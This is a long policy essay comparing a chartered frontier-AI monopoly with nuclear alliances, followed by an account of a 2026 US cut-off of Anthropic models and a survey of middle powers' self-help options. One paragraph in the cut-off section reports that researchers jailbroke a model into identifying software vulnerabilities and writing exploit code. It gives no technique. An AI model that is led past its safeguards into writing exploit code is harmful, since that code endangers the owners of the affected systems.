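The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He observed that a state hardly needs to tell anyone it will defend its own territory, but must work hard to persuade others that it will fight for someone else's. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, it looked irrational for the United States to deliberately start a nuclear war on Germany's behalf.

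Schelling's answer was that the guarantor can threaten to take steps that might lead to a war neither side wants, rather than threaten to start one deliberately. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose that conquering the ally is worth 10 to an attacker, that keeping it safe is worth 50 to the guarantor, and that each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to start that war on purpose, because the guarantor would lose 1,000 to save 50. But if the guarantor sends troops into the fighting and this creates a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, each side's expected loss is 20. The guarantor will accept that loss to protect something worth 50, but it is too large for an attacker who would gain only 10.

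In this example, any risk between about 1 and 5 percent would deter the attacker but not the guarantor. If both valued the ally equally, any risk that deterred the attacker would also deter the guarantor. Extended deterrence therefore depends on the guarantor caring more about the ally than the attacker does, or at least appearing to.

Stationing troops in the ally's country is the usual way to show this. Schelling asked what the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet forces around them, and answered that they could die, after which the United States could hardly stop fighting. President Kennedy gave the French president, Charles de Gaulle, a similar explanation in Paris in 1961. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he said American troops were in Europe so that an attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically"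 an attack on the United States. The United States has 28,500 troops in South Korea, according to *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank.

Even with troops stationed abroad, the guarantor needs its own reason to fight. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, the United States withdrew from Lebanon within months. In Europe's case, Kennedy told de Gaulle that the United States would face certain defeat if an enemy took over the continent's resources and manpower. Reputation is another reason, because a government that abandons one ally gives all the others cause to doubt it.

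Kennedy also pointed to the Korean War, in which the United States had moved in "unhesitatingly", but that example counts against his argument too. Washington had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 and had not promised to defend it. The United States was willing to fight, but North Korea did not expect it to, so that willingness did not deter the invasion.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, estimated that the American promise to retaliate needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. A small chance of losing its cities can deter an attacker, but an ally whose survival depends on the promise will worry about even a small chance of being abandoned.

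### How much control do the allies have?

Several European members of NATO take part in nuclear sharing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in their countries for their aircraft to carry, and both Washington and the host government must agree before anyone uses one. A host government can therefore refuse to let its pilots carry out a nuclear strike, but it cannot order one, and it has no say over American submarines or long-range missiles. All the allies except France also discuss nuclear policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

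South Korea has no American nuclear weapons on its soil. In 2023, the United States and South Korea created a Nuclear Consultative Group under the Washington Declaration. According to *Breaking Bad*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the group was meant to strengthen deterrence against North Korea and to convince South Korea that it did not need its own bomb. The United States also sought a written commitment that South Korea would remain a non-nuclear state.

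In one respect, South Korea entrusts more to the United States than most allies do, because in a war an American general would command its troops as well as his own. The South Korean government wants that authority back and hopes to settle on a target year for the transfer by the end of 2026. The two armies are testing in three stages whether a South Korean general could lead the combined command.

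These arrangements give allies less formal control than a founding government would have under Forethought's proposal for an AI project, which offers each founder a kill switch and part of the key to the model weights. The critic can fairly say that Germany and South Korea have accepted weaker terms than the ones Japan should refuse according to the self-help argument. But the allies' main protection came from their own armies and from the American interest in keeping their countries out of Soviet or Chinese hands, rather than from the sharing arrangements.

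### De Gaulle's doubt

The State Department's account of Kennedy and de Gaulle's 1961 talk about NATO, parts of which are still classified, does not contain the question de Gaulle is often said to have asked, whether Kennedy would sacrifice New York to save Paris. *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says de Gaulle received no reply, but in the State Department's account Kennedy answered his doubts at length.

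De Gaulle reasoned that the founders of NATO had relied on an American near-monopoly of nuclear weapons, which let the United States defend Europe with little danger to itself. By 1961, each superpower could destroy the other, so he expected Washington to use nuclear weapons only if it felt that its own territory was directly threatened. He feared that the superpowers might instead fight with short-range nuclear weapons, which would devastate Europe and leave both of them unharmed. When Kennedy insisted that American and European territory were the same for purposes of defence, de Gaulle said that he believed him, but asked whether one could be certain. He thought that in Kennedy's place, he would not know when he would use the weapons. If so, even an honest promise is a poor guide to what a president will do.

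Kennedy asked how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would convince the Germans that it would use them to defend Germany. The same doubt could pass from one country to the next without end. De Gaulle answered that France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence because the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. But he opposed a German bomb, whose disadvantages he thought would far outweigh its advantages. He was asking Germans to accept a dependence that he considered unacceptable for France, a position that a French realist could defend but a German realist would have no reason to share.

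He had another objection that did not depend on whether the Americans would come. He thought people stop obeying a government that is not responsible for defending them, and he suggested that this had contributed to a recent revolt by French generals. His objection is close to the moral reading of the self-help argument, in which a government wrongs its citizens by giving up the means to protect them. It would apply to a frontier AI monopoly even if the holder were completely reliable.

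France had tested its first bomb before Kennedy gave his answer. An earlier French government had set a 1960 deadline for the test before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France met it. *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) recounts that in September 1958 de Gaulle also proposed that the United States, Britain and France decide jointly on the use of nuclear weapons. He did not get that, but he could build the bomb without anyone's consent. French bombers went on nuclear alert in 1964, and the first missile submarine began its patrols in 1972.

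Other French officials shared his doubt. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, an American diplomat reported that the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, considered it "entirely unrealistic" to expect nuclear retaliation to save Europe. The diplomat was unsure how far this reflected de Gaulle's own view.

Washington did not welcome the French programme. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963), a memorandum to Kennedy, Under Secretary of State George Ball argued against assisting it. He expected de Gaulle to accept help only without political conditions, and he thought giving it on those terms would endanger American interests in Europe and NATO. Some allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the American promise to defend them, but others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, did so because Washington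 would not let them have both that promise and a bomb.

France's policy fits the weak version of the self-help conclusion. France remained an ally and benefited from American protection while it built a force it could use if that protection failed.

### Europe looks for a second guarantor

In 2025 and 2026, several European governments began to add their own hedge. Britain and France stated in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025) that their nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and that both countries would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. They also set up a joint steering group. According to the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with anyone but the United States, and France had never said publicly that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with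 any country.

Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, went further. Speaking at a submarine base on 2 March, the French president announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing their number. Under a policy he called "forward deterrence", allies could join French nuclear exercises, and French aircraft that carry nuclear weapons could disperse to allied bases. The idea that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders goes back to a government paper of 1972, according to Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, and the exercises and deployments give it a practical form.

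Macron said that the French president alone would decide on the use of France's nuclear weapons and on what counted as a vital interest. He offered no "guarantee" in the strict sense, and added that other nuclear alliances do not provide one either, even when they have plans and procedures. He thought a rigid guarantee would be unwise because it would lower the threshold for nuclear war and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

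Ambiguity can help deterrence because the attacker has to fear the worst interpretation. In an AI charter it would have the opposite effect, because the weaker states would have to fear the worst interpretation and the holder could reinterpret vague clauses.

By September, ten countries had joined: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. Italy declined, and the three Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, are not included. On 20 and 21 October, British fighters escorted French ones on a simulated nuclear strike, according to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow*. Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026) reports another exercise in November, without nuclear weapons.

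None of the partners is leaving the American alliance. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, describes the French policy as a complement to NATO's deterrent, with no sharing of decisions or transfer of nuclear weapons. The UK government (2026) welcomed Macron's proposals and repeated that its own weapons remain committed to NATO's defence. According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), one aim of the French offer is to prevent proliferation, so it is partly meant to spare other Europeans from having to develop their own nuclear weapons as France did.

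The French promise raises the same doubts that de Gaulle had about the American one. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Russia at Sciences Po in Paris, told the Wall Street Journal that it was unclear whether Moscow believed France would risk retaliation against Paris to defend Warsaw. Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel replied, much as de Gaulle had in 1961, that France shares a continent with its neighbours. Europeans who are turning to France because they worry about American elections also worry about the next French one. The party of Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls for the presidential election of April 2027, has implicitly endorsed the policy, but the nuclear expert Bruno Tertrais still expects that a president from her party would make France less credible to both Russia and its allies.

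They are also spending more on their own forces. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Europe : la France veut étendre son parapluie nucléaire à 10 pays* (2026) cites a forecast by the Council of the European Union that EU members' military spending will reach €454 billion in 2026. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the French project to take 10 to 15 years. A hedge that slow helps a country only if the country starts well before it needs the protection.

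### What South Koreans want

American officials still affirm the promise to South Korea. At the Nuclear Consultative Group's sixth meeting, in Seoul on 11 June 2026, the two sides agreed to strengthen extended deterrence, according to Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026). The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that further talks were planned for the second week of December.

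Other signals have been less reassuring. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026* (2026) reported that on 18 August President Trump ordered a smaller American role in the annual joint exercise and called for talks with North Korea's leader. CNA's *South Korea and US vow close cooperation on North Korea* (2026) reported that analysts feared Trump's unpredictability could strain American alliances in Asia. The American and South Korean defence ministers then postponed their annual meeting until early 2027, which the Pentagon attributed to scheduling conflicts. The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026) expects the delay to set back the transfer of wartime command. The Asan Institute notes that Washington also wants South Korea to take "primary responsibility" for its conventional defence and American troops there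 to be ready for missions elsewhere.

Two surveys measured public opinion in 2026. The Asan Institute questioned a weighted sample of 1,000 people from 7 to 11 February, and Gallup Korea questioned 1,001 adults from 25 to 27 August. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports the Gallup survey but does not give Gallup's exact wording.

| Survey | Question | Result |
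|---|---|---|
| Asan | Opinion on the statement that South Korea should develop nuclear weapons | 80 percent support, 14 percent oppose |
| Asan | The same, if it could lead to international sanctions | 63 percent support |
| Asan | The same, if it could weaken trust and lead American forces to leave | 52 percent support, 35 percent oppose |
| Asan | Would the United States use nuclear weapons if North Korea attacked South Korea with them? | 59 percent think so |
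| Asan | The same, even at the risk of its own security | 49.5 percent think so |
| Gallup Korea | Should South Korea possess nuclear weapons independently? (as reported) | 65 percent agree, 30 percent disagree |

Distrust of Washington explains only part of South Koreans' support for building a bomb. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the share of Asan's respondents who expected the United States to retaliate rose from 49 to 59 percent, but support for a South Korean bomb also rose, from 76 to 80 percent. About 97 percent considered the alliance necessary. In Gallup's survey, 58 percent of those who did not believe North Korea would start a war still wanted the bomb. Many South Koreans seem to want nuclear weapons in addition to the American promise, as France did, although some may want them for prestige.

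The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In an earlier survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60 percent supported nuclear armament, but only 36 to 37 percent did so if it brought sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Asan and Gallup asked different questions, so the gap between Asan's 80 percent and Gallup's 65 percent does not show that opinion changed between February and August. Despite majority support for nuclear armament, the South Korean government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it still relies on a promise that half of Asan's respondents were not confident the United States would keep if American cities were threatened.

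### Is an AI monopoly like an alliance?

If the United States broke its promise to defend them, Germany or South Korea would be in serious danger, but each would still have an army and could eventually build nuclear weapons. Members of an AI monopoly would also keep their armies, but they would give up the ability to develop the systems that might determine whether those armies were any use. If models somewhat behind the frontier were good enough for defence, and the charter allowed members to develop them, their position would resemble that of an ally today. But if the monopoly's holder could disable an army that lacked frontier AI, a member's army would give it little protection.

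The United States has also needed its allies because it has rivals. Kennedy's argument that losing Europe would mean defeat made sense only because the Soviet Union might gain it. This rivalry gave even the weakest allies some leverage, including Iceland, a founding member of NATO that has no army and so might seem to have entrusted its survival to others without a hedge. In 1976, during a dispute with Britain over fishing, Iceland threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavik, which helped the alliance watch for Soviet submarines. Britain then accepted most of Iceland's demands. Under a frontier AI monopoly, a country like Iceland would lack this leverage because there would be no rival to make its location so valuable.

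A larger difference is that America's allies rely on it to defend them, while an AI charter must also stop the holder from attacking the countries that rely on the charter. Allies without nuclear weapons already depend on American restraint, since they could not retaliate in kind against an American nuclear attack. Hardly anyone in Tokyo or Berlin has worried about such an attack, though allies have some reason to question American restraint. In January 2025, Trump declined to rule out military or economic pressure to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

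This second promise has mostly been easy to believe because the United States would gain so little by breaking it. It could destroy Japan with nuclear weapons, but it could not use them to run Japan's factories or govern its people. Attacking one ally would also drive the others away, perhaps towards Russia or China. With a monopoly on frontier AI, the holder might be able to subdue a country without destroying it or occupying it with a large army, and the other allies would have nobody to turn to. Allies have therefore trusted American restraint under conditions that a monopoly would weaken.

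Extended deterrence might still offer some protection against the holder. In Schelling's logic, a guarantor protects an ally by creating a risk that the attacker will not accept. If the holder attacked Germany, France might create such a risk, provided its submarines could survive the holder's first strike. France designed its 2026 arrangements against Russia, but they could then also serve as a hedge against an AI monopoly. This would work only if France cared more about Germany than the holder did about conquering it, and it would do little against pressure too mild to justify a nuclear war. It would not protect Brazil unless a nuclear power had a strong interest in Brazil's survival.

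Finally, a country can leave an alliance or depend on it less. France left NATO's military command, and South Korea is negotiating to regain wartime command of its forces. But independence takes time. Twelve years passed between France's first nuclear test and its first submarine patrol, and the United States protected it from much of the danger in between. A country that left a frontier AI monopoly could not expect the holder to protect it while it tried to catch up. It could also lose access to the holder's systems at once, as American allies learned when Washington cut off a leading AI model in June 2026. A charter that let members keep their researchers and computing capacity would make their dependence easier to reverse.

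### What the precedent proves

The strong version of the self-help conclusion is false as a prediction. Capable governments have relied for generations on a promise they could not enforce for their survival, and most still do after a year that gave them good reason to doubt it. A realist can reply that they had no better choice. That may be true, but if the premise is that governments must never trust such promises, whatever the alternatives, then having worse alternatives doesn't justify an exception. A country that joined an AI monopoly could also say that it had no better choice.

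Alliances are weaker evidence that such trust is wise. No enemy has ever attacked a protected ally with nuclear weapons, so no American president has had to choose between an ally and an American city. A long period without such an attack can also be partly luck. An arrangement with an independent 2 percent chance of failing each year would have about a 24 percent chance of lasting 70 years.

The allies also kept something to fall back on, such as an army, a nuclear industry, a valuable base or the option of dealing with another great power. They accepted dependence but rarely gave up every means of limiting it, so their record fits the weak version of the conclusion much better than the strong one.

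The differences make most of the strong conclusion sound advice again for a non-nuclear state that has no physical control over the AI systems and faces a permanent holder without rivals. Such a state would lack both the leverage that made American protection dependable and a realistic way out. Much less of the conclusion holds as advice if the charter expires, if members control part of the systems, or if nuclear powers that the holder cannot disarm are willing to protect others. A government could then accept the charter on terms much like those its predecessors accepted in NATO, provided it secured its hedge before the holder's lead made one impossible.

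## What did the 2026 cut-off of American AI models show?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two of the most capable AI models then available. America's defence treaties with its allies did not cover their access to American AI. The controls lasted 18 days. According to the National Law Review (2026), they were the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Writers who distrust dependence on the United States still cite them.

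### The order of 12 June

The models belonged to the American company Anthropic. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it had let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided each met the company's security requirements. Many of these organisations ran power, water or communications systems, or wrote software that other countries relied on. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India.

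A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners received it.

The government's order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the Commerce Department had sent a private letter requiring a licence for any such access. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models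 off for everyone, including Americans, but left its other models on.

### Why did the government do it?

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials, which set off a frenzied process inside the administration.

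Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Amazon's report is not public. heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* mentions a security researcher who said she had seen the report and also considered the order disproportionate.

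The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. A foreign government could hardly tell how much of the order was about security and how much was about the dispute with Anthropic.

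### Who regained Mythos, and when?

The two versions came back on different dates.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to a few trusted partners | Available to the public |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce clears more than 100 American institutions | Still off |
| 30 June | Controls end, but Anthropic is still arranging access for other partners | Controls end |
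| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Returns for users worldwide |

Accounts differ on who received Anthropic's Mythos model in the partial release of 26 June. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes the recipients as American cybersecurity firms. But Anthropic's announcement, which the article quotes, refers to "US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", and Anthropic calls the model itself a cybersecurity product. Semafor, which broke the story, counted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, which fits Anthropic's wording better. GovCon Wire reported that the Commerce Department did not say how it chose them.

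Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the approved institutions and of Anthropic. Some foreigners therefore regained access to Mythos 5 that day through their American employers, while their governments still had none.

It is less clear when foreign partners regained access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing these partners with the US government, even though the controls had ended. In its 1 July update, Anthropic reported that access to both models "is now restored" but did not mention foreign partners. The end of the controls allowed Anthropic to serve these partners but gave them no right to be served.

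The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had it. The Next Web (2026) reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost their access without notice. This is probably wrong about ENISA, which seems to have lost only an invitation to use the model. The same article reports that the agency was still negotiating for access a few days earlier, and Outlook Business, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes it as invited to join.

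### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a softer restriction. On 26 June, it released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as a preview for partners the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues (2026), says in one place that the administration apparently strong-armed OpenAI and in another that it barred the model's public release. Altman's is the only first-hand account, but a company is unlikely to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down its main competitor's best product.

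The government later dropped this restriction too. By 18 July, GPT-5.6 Sol was competing strongly with Fable 5, and *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) credits this competition with forcing Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscriptions.

From 26 to 30 June, though, ordinary foreign customers could use neither company's newest model. A European bank that had contracts with both companies to avoid depending on either would still have depended on one government.

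### What did the allies say and do?

The European Commission reacted mildly. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, agreed on 14 June that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but objected to the form of the US response, as Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* reports. The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

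Others were blunter. In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, Aziz-Rohlje (2026) announced that the liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the decision and wanted faster investment in European computing. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Next Web reports that Downing Street privately asked the White House to exempt the United Kingdom and was told there was "zero chance".

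The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, and that President Macron said he expected progress within weeks. Their joint statement made a smaller commitment, to ask officials and experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Nine days later, Lutnick also wrote of "trusted partners", but the institutions on his list were American.

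No public evidence shows that allied protests shortened the cut-off. Anthropic's executives negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. According to DW, his terms for lifting the controls required Anthropic to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

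Some of what looks like a European response to the cut-off was already under way. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2026) records that the Commission published its strategy for reducing technological dependence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The cut-off therefore cannot have caused the strategy, but it gave the strategy's supporters a better argument.

### The case against depending on America

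Leicht, writing within days of the order, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. He thinks the administration wanted to solve a domestic cybersecurity problem and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, officials did not mean to hurt the allies, but did not seriously consider them either. He calls the cut-off "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy and thinks governments that protested or tried to negotiate misunderstood it, because they assumed that something so bad for them must be about them.

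An ally that fears betrayal can try to stay on good terms with the president or make itself useful, but neither helps if nobody in Washington considers the ally when making the decision. Leicht adds that the American executive acts on improvised evidence and personal loyalties while Congress is paralysed. He concludes that economic incentives do not truly bind such a government, so no ally can rely on American frontier AI.

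He also warns against overreacting. He still thinks the best course for other countries is to build leverage, sign access agreements and make American companies depend on them in turn. He reserves the more drastic option, a frontier project of their own, for a future in which that fails.

Writing in October, Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the episode a "stark reminder" that much of the world depends on the whims of one government. They see it as the start of a regime in which the United States restricts access to the best AI systems, and they expect more aggressive restrictions if AI progress accelerates. Their forecast depends on how fast AI improves and how far ahead the best systems stay, and the June episode provides little evidence about either.

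### Three replies

The US government chose how long the cut-off would last, and foreign customers had no date to plan around in the meantime. Defenders of the United States can point out that Fable 5 came back after about 19 days, and that few foreign users can have come to depend on it because they had had it for only three days before the cut-off. But one interruption is not enough evidence for a business to assume that the next will also last three weeks.

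Other models stayed available. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best public model, and if Anthropic's tests are right, much weaker models could do everything that had alarmed the government. The loss was therefore small for most users. It may have been larger for organisations that needed the strongest tools for finding flaws in their own networks, since Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Access to the alternatives also depended partly on American restraint, because the same letter could have listed Opus 4.8.

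The most interesting reply is that the order was not aimed at allies, because Leicht agrees with it and still reaches his conclusion. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* finds the order significant because it treated allies and adversaries alike. One can see this as carelessness that a better-organised government would avoid. But the reported concern about a South Korean company makes it harder to claim that allies did not matter to the decision.

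The events of 26 June are better evidence on this point than those of 12 June. By 26 June, the government had had two weeks to think, the British had reportedly asked for an exemption, and the G7 had discussed a scheme for partners. The government still restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. Four days later, it lifted the controls for everyone, which suggests that it gave Americans priority but did not intend to exclude allies permanently.

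### What can the episode test?

The episode is good evidence that access to American AI can end within hours, without notice to other governments and without a change of leadership in Washington. Anthropic says it prepared the Glasswing extension of 2 June in close collaboration with the US government, among others. Ten days later, the same administration barred all foreigners from the company's newest models. The extension covered Mythos Preview and the order covered its successors, so this was not quite a reversal. But it fits premise 3 of the self-help argument, that the holder's intentions can change, and shows how quickly they can.

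The June 2026 cut-off is not evidence about whether a charter would hold, because there was no charter. Nobody had promised Germany or Japan continued access, so the United States broke no promise to them. Supporters and critics of a chartered monopoly can therefore only guess how a charter would work. A supporter can fairly say that the cut-off shows the danger of having no charter, and a critic can answer that a government willing to act this abruptly might treat a charter the same way.

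There was no real monopoly either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi models stayed available throughout, and foreign laboratories could still train their own systems. Under a frontier AI monopoly, a state that lost access could fall back only on the holder's older models, if the holder allowed it, or on whatever old or small models it was still permitted to run, so a similar cut-off would do much more harm. The episode also makes the holder's incentives look better than they would be under a monopoly, because Anthropic's shutdown deprived Americans of the models too. American customers and a company worth $965 billion had strong reasons to press for a quick end. A holder that could tell citizens from foreigners could cut off only the foreigners, and would face less of that pressure at home.

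Nobody attacked the countries that lost access, which is the most important fact for the self-help argument. If a 19-day interruption occurred at random once a year, customers would still have the best model about 95 percent of the time and the second best for the rest, and a hospital or a bank could plan for that. A country that used the model to defend its networks would care mainly about whether the interruption came during an attack. Random cut-offs would seldom coincide with attacks if attacks were rare, but they would coincide every time if the holder of the model were the attacker, because it would choose both dates. The June 2026 cut-off is evidence only about random interruptions. A state can tolerate an unreliable supplier more easily than an enemy, and the cut-off concerns a supplier's reliability, which is a separate issue from the doubts about American military guarantees.

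The episode does reveal a legal gap that the drafters of a charter would have to close. In June, the government sent Anthropic a letter and the company switched off the models itself, without the need for troops or a new law. The legal basis was unsettled, and it remained so because Anthropic complied and negotiated. Reddie explains that export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's model weights stayed in the United States and foreigners only used them. To call that an export, the government has to rely on the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled knowledge to a foreigner counts as exporting it even if both parties are in America.

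Moving half of the data centres abroad, as Forethought proposes, would not by itself remove this risk. Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", which implies the original controls also applied to dealings between foreigners outside the United States. A host government such as Japan could defy American law and keep the machines on its soil running, but the project's American staff and contractors might have to stop work. The members would therefore need an exemption from export controls, preferably in an act of Congress, and their own staff who could run the systems without American help.

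## Would relying on themselves make states safer?

According to Premise 4 of the self-help argument, a state must not stake its survival on a promise it cannot enforce. This is good advice only if the state would be safer without the promise. A state that refuses to join a frontier AI monopoly must still live in a world with frontier AI. It could build its own systems (alone or with partners), control something the leading developers need, rely on open-weight models, or threaten to sabotage a rival's project.

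The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes mid-sized economies as caught between dependency and weakness. They risk data theft, restricted service and poor terms of trade if they adopt American or Chinese AI systems, but may fall behind in productivity, science and military power if they don't.

How well self-help would work depends partly on the technology. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues describe four scenarios based on two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, because leading laboratories learn to stop others from copying their models and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict access. The other three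 scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", have slower progress, a smaller gap, or both.

In scenarios where the gap is small, a state can download most of what it needs. In Chokepoint World, a state would most want its own means of protection but would find them hardest to get. No government knows which scenario is coming, so the Carnegie study recommends preparations that would be useful in several of them.

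### Building a frontier model

A national frontier model is the purest form of self-help, but hardly any state can afford one. According to *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), the United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity. They released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries together released 13. ECFR considers sovereign models more secure than dependence on a superpower, but thinks catching up would probably cost too much for any middle power alone.

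The Gulf states have more money to spare than most. *The new non-alignment* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that their sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. It also argues that legal authority over a company extends to its models, wherever they run. A state with its own developer would therefore be safe from an order like the American one of June 2026. But if that developer trained its models on imported chips, the state would still depend on whoever controlled the chip supply.

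Middle powers could share the cost. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need to spend something like $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is about a quarter of what EU members would spend on their armed forces over four years at the 2026 rate. Rich democracies could pay it if they thought their survival was at stake, but they have so far committed much less. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories", which would each hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, have a budget of €20 billion, less than a twentieth of Leicht's figure.

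ECFR proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would open their computing centres to one another in return for a financial contribution, and do joint research on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots, in the hope of reaching the frontier more cheaply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China, and recommends that such countries pool capabilities and buy from each other so that they keep a real choice between the two.

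Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus as a precedent because European countries merged their efforts to break an American monopoly on large aircraft. But Airbus could sell aircraft while it caught up, and nobody's survival depended on how long that took. An AI coalition might not have enough time, because the leaders can use their best models to build the next ones, invest their revenue in more computing power and stop competitors from doing the same, as *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* points out. Leicht's earlier *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advised middle powers against building models at all, because they were so far behind in energy, computing power and talent.

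Even a successful coalition would leave each member relying on the others' promises. Germany would be safer with access to a European model than with none, but only if France, or whichever country hosted the machines, kept its word.

### Leverage over supplies

A state that cannot build frontier AI may control something that frontier developers need. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe already controls several chokepoints in world trade and could use them to deter economic coercion by the United States or China. Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

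Keeping an existing chokepoint costs far less than building a frontier model, though using it means losing sales and risking retaliation. Few states have one. The Netherlands has its chipmaking machines, and Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. Taiwan's position in semiconductors goes back to investments it made in the early 1980s, so a country that wants a new chokepoint must start long before it needs one.

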